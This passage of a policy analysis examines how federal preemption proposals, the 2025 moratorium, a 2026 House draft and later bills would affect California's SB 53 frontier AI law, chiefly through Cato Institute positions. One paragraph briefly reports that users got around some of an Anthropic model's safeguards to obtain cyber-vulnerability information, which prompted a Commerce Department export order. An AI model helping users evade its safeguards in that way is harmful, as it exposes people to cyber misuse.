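SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. No lawsuit against it was known as of early December 2026, though a minor case could have gone unnoticed. Some of the companies best placed to sue have little reason to, since Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI wants a stronger version. xAI, which is based in Palo Alto, seems a likelier plaintiff, and the Justice Department could also sue.

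The closest thing to a test of SB 53 is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which makes AI companies disclose what they used to train their models. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's defence that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency. Courts use that language in First Amendment cases when they weigh a state's reasons for making a company speak. A win for xAI could endanger SB 53's publication duties without any court deciding whether they burden interstate commerce.

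## What Cato wants Congress to do

Cato wants Congress to set the rules for AI development and stop states from setting their own. Huddleston prefers a statute to an executive order because the next president can revoke an order. In the Cato Institute post on preemption, she also says that creating "legislation" by executive order is worrying whichever party is in power.

The statute should be a ceiling, meaning that states couldn't add to it. Huddleston makes this point in her 2025 filing about data privacy, citing a 2022 federal bill that would have blocked new state laws but left many existing ones in place, so small firms would still have had to comply with those. A federal floor on frontier AI would let California keep SB 53 and add to it, while a ceiling would displace SB 53 even if the federal rules were weaker.

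She would give federal agencies only narrow powers. Her model is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which gives the Federal Trade Commission specific authority to deal with a particular harm. The Department of Transportation may decide how its rules apply to self-driving cars, she says, but it shouldn't regulate chatbots just because they can give traffic information.

States would keep control of their own use of AI, such as police use and procurement, and could still enforce generally applicable laws. It is uncertain which laws would count as generally applicable. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the Institute for Law and AI, found no court decisions that shed much light on what the phrase would mean for AI preemption, and expects the question to take years to settle. SB 53 clearly wouldn't qualify, since it covers only AI developers. But if California required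 every company with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for preventing mass-casualty accidents, the law would cover chemical plants as well as AI companies, and Huddleston's principle doesn't make clear whether it should be preempted.

### The internet precedents

Huddleston cites two laws from the 1990s as examples of Congress preventing a patchwork. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for taxation, though they could still charge ordinary sales tax. Congress repeatedly extended the three-year ban and eventually made it permanent. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) cites this history in favour of overriding California's AI rules.

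Critics say the tax law was too narrow to serve as a precedent. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, points out that the law dealt with one well-defined activity and had explicit guidelines and an expiry date. The closest AI equivalent would be a ban on state taxes on chatbot subscriptions, which would not affect SB 53.

Section 230, passed in 1996, went further. It overrides state rules that would make a website liable for what its users post, including ordinary defamation law. It is an awkward model for Huddleston's proposal because she wants generally applicable laws, such as defamation law, to keep governing AI.

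Both laws show that Congress can act early and that the result can last. They are weaker evidence that blocking state AI safety laws would be wise, since neither displaced anything like a requirement that companies disclose how they manage catastrophic risk.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress's first serious attempt at AI preemption was far broader. The House version would have barred states from regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years, except through laws of general applicability and laws meant to encourage AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Senate Republicans then tried to make the moratorium a condition of receiving federal money. They were using a budget bill, and the Senate's Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of such bills (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the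 moratorium.

SB 53 was still a bill at the time. The House version would almost certainly have made it unenforceable until 2035, because a state could not impose requirements on AI that it didn't also impose on comparable systems without AI. Under the Senate version, California could have kept such a law by giving up the federal funding.

Huddleston supported the moratorium because it would give Congress time to debate a national policy before a patchwork of state laws developed. The main objection was that Congress might never adopt one. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, noted that preemption traditionally replaces state laws with a federal standard, whereas the moratorium would have removed them without replacing them. Even the tobacco industry accepted federal warning labels when it asked Congress to override state smoking rules in 1965.

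LawAI also called the moratorium unprecedented, but conceded that deregulatory preemption is neither new nor always a bad idea. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. LawAI objected partly to the timing, comparing dividing authority over a new technology in advance to furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn the blueprints.

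Huddleston replies that generally applicable laws would still apply without state AI laws. She also thinks many of the harms people worry about come from bad actors rather than from the technology. Her argument works well for a scam that uses a cloned voice, but it is weaker for SB 53's advance disclosures.

The moratorium's breadth also worried people who had no interest in frontier models. A state law requiring chatbots to respond safely when a child mentions suicide applies only to AI, so the general-law exception would probably not have exempted it. The Center for American Progress preferred the approach of earlier federal privacy bills, which would have overridden some state laws and preserved others that protected consumers and civil rights.

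An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, also raised a constitutional problem. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. Congress has to regulate private actors instead, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. The article argues that the moratorium did neither. A defender could reply that it implicitly gave developers a right to work free of state AI rules, much as the airline law did for airlines. Cato's texts on preemption don't address the article's objection. A statute that put duties directly on developers would largely avoid it.

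### From the executive order to a White House framework

The administration next tried to act without Congress. Huddleston thought parts of the draft order that leaked in November 2025 were harmless, since the Justice Department could already sue states. She was more critical of having the Federal Trade Commission determine which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI, because federal officials would then be judging what is true. She also noted that the draft tied federal broadband grants to state AI policy, much as the failed legislation had.

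President Trump signed the order on 11 December, but it couldn't repeal SB 53, which took effect three weeks later. According to a CQ Roll Call report carried by ArcaMax, the order also called for a legislative proposal that would let states keep their laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and government use of AI. This partly addressed the complaint about breadth.

In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion of the order, Alasdair Phillips-Robins expected it to discourage some Republican legislators but provoke many Democratic state governments. Scott Singer predicted that states would remain central to American AI policy in 2026. Singer has been right so far, as Illinois enacted its frontier law in July.

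In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to treat model development as a federal matter, but to leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. A law based on the framework would probably displace SB 53's main duties. A Cato Institute post called the framework "a starting point, not a final answer". It supported the division of authority but expressed doubt that the recommended age checks could protect privacy. In a Cato Institute statement, Kevin Frazier was more enthusiastic and warned that AI would "drown in red tape" if states kept regulating out of fear.

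Cato doesn't support every federal AI bill, and evidently objects to a uniform national rule if it is strict. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee drafted a 291-page bill that she presented as carrying out Trump's agenda. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers, required audits for political bias and let individuals sue. In another post, Cato said the bill would slow development, chill speech and expose small companies to lawsuits they couldn't afford. Cato suggested clarifying how existing law applies instead.

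### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft much closer to what Cato wants. CQ Roll Call's Mollenkamp reported that the 269-page draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, an idea for which Trahan had already faced significant pushback. It would preserve state laws on how people use or deploy AI, generally applicable laws and common law remedies.

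In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) welcomed the draft, whatever its details, as a sign that Congress recognised its role. She repeated four principles from 2023: look first at existing regulations, prevent a patchwork, improve AI education, and put safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

The draft would replace SB 53 with very similar rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists definitions of "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident", "frontier AI framework" and "large frontier developer", all terms that also appear in the California law. According to a longer Cato Institute analysis, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a transparency report with each new model.

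The draft would also require independent audits, which SB 53 does not. The audits would take place twice a year, starting a year after the bill passes. Since the provisions expire after three years, a company might go through four or five audits before Congress had to decide whether to renew the provisions. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license and oversee the auditors.

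In its mostly favourable analysis, Cato says the transparency rules make companies "show their work" while leaving them free to manage risk as they see fit. If something goes wrong, regulators can check the documents to see whether the company was negligent. The case for SB 53 is much the same, though Cato never mentions the California law in the analysis. Cato worries that the industry could capture the licensing system, but thinks outside auditors might protect companies from officials who invent safety concerns to punish them.

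After praising these, Cato can't easily object to the substance of SB 53's disclosure rules. It could reasonably reply that the burden is worth accepting once but not from fifty states. But that argument is about who should regulate, and it doesn't support the view that such rules are too burdensome for the technology.

Cato's main reservation is that the system would expire so soon. SB 53 would stay on California's books while preempted, so the state could probably enforce it again if Congress let the preemption lapse. Preemption might never reach some parts of SB 53, because the public computing cluster doesn't regulate developers and the whistleblower protections are partly employment law. Cato also doubts that states can confine the effects of their laws on AI use to their own borders, since companies may adopt one state's rule nationwide.

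In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered it harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. Bullock and Cato both like much of the bill but disagree about whether its benefits justify that preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also accepts a federal framework in principle, but only if it meets minimum conditions for serving the public interest.

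The draft is also good evidence that Congress can learn from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft incorporates many provisions of existing state frontier laws, with some important adjustments. Huddleston responds to this kind of argument that the "laboratories of democracy" can also do economic damage beyond their borders, and that states should provide models only on matters within those borders. If California had followed that advice, Obernolte and Trahan could still have drawn on the companies' voluntary commitments, but not on a binding law that had been in force since January.

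### When the federal government withdrew a model

Huddleston warned in late 2025 that a badly written preemption law might give "greater unchecked authority over this technology to the administrative state". Eight days after the draft's release, the administration showed that it already had substantial authority over AI.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce the order reliably, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government was reacting to evidence that users could get around some of Fable's safeguards and obtain information about cyber vulnerabilities. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s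 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Cato objected the next day. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, complained that the public had learned of the decision from Anthropic and that no company could have planned for it. Frazier also doubted that the export rules were meant to cover AI models, and asked why other companies with similar models hadn't received letters. Rozenshtein, who often writes with Frazier, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

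In July, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) went further, calling the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's approval process but thought the arrangement was in some ways worse, because a formal agency has to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. In August, after reports that the White House would keep its voluntary testing framework secret, *Cato's Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026) quoted Londoño asking how the public would know that the tested models were safe, and whether a company could still be liable for a false safety claim.

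Cato applied its worry about federal power to an administration whose preemption policy it broadly supported. The episode still complicates the case against state laws. Huddleston's worst case is a single state's rule that makes a product unavailable nationwide. Here a federal department did that with one letter, and SB 53 gives California no similar power. The state law also partly addresses the questions Londoño asked in August, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

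This does not mean that preemption caused the problem, because the Commerce Department relied on existing export law and could have sent the same letter whether or not SB 53 existed. Cato wants Congress to write clear limits and a proper process into law. That would help only if the new process replaced the old powers, and Cato's account of the Great American AI Act mentions no limit on export controls. A president could sign the bill, gain a national standard free of state interference, and still use export controls to withdraw a model.

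### The later bills and the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which followed that summer, proposed narrower preemption. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving deployment and use to the states. If "new" means laws passed after the act, SB 53 would stay in force, but California might be unable to add the mandatory verification Newsom is now considering. Huddleston criticised the 2022 privacy bill for sparing existing state laws in this way. The foundation also praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute, which fits Huddleston's concern about static rules. Cato doesn't appear to have published an assessment of the act.

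A senior policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune in August 2026 that Congress needed to act because developers had no clear legal obligations and agencies had no formal direction. The claim about developers is not quite true in California, where SB 53 had been in force for seven months.

In October, Londoño conditionally welcomed Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, saying that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute." Without preemption, SB 53 would remain in force alongside the federal framework, though California could still choose to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

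Even before the elections, Congress had become more willing to regulate AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, though *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) cautioned that the process might not be quick. The Democrats' victory in November made strict rules more likely to pass Congress. Londoño sees an opportunity in this because the president, who has said he prefers a light touch, can veto any bill, so members who want a law will have to moderate it.

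The argument is plausible, but the president can't use the veto to make Congress pass preemption. Democrats who like the state laws can refuse to support it, and SB 53 stays in force if no bill passes. Trump's preference for light regulation is also less dependable than it was before June. Londoño had warned in a Washington Examiner opinion piece that an administration that met every advance with panic and heavier regulation could hardly be said to have a policy.

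Some people outside Cato also want Congress in charge. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress rather than the states must act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They want "decisive action", which may well mean more regulation than Cato would accept. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Cato could then get national rules, but from a Congress that wants them stricter than California's.
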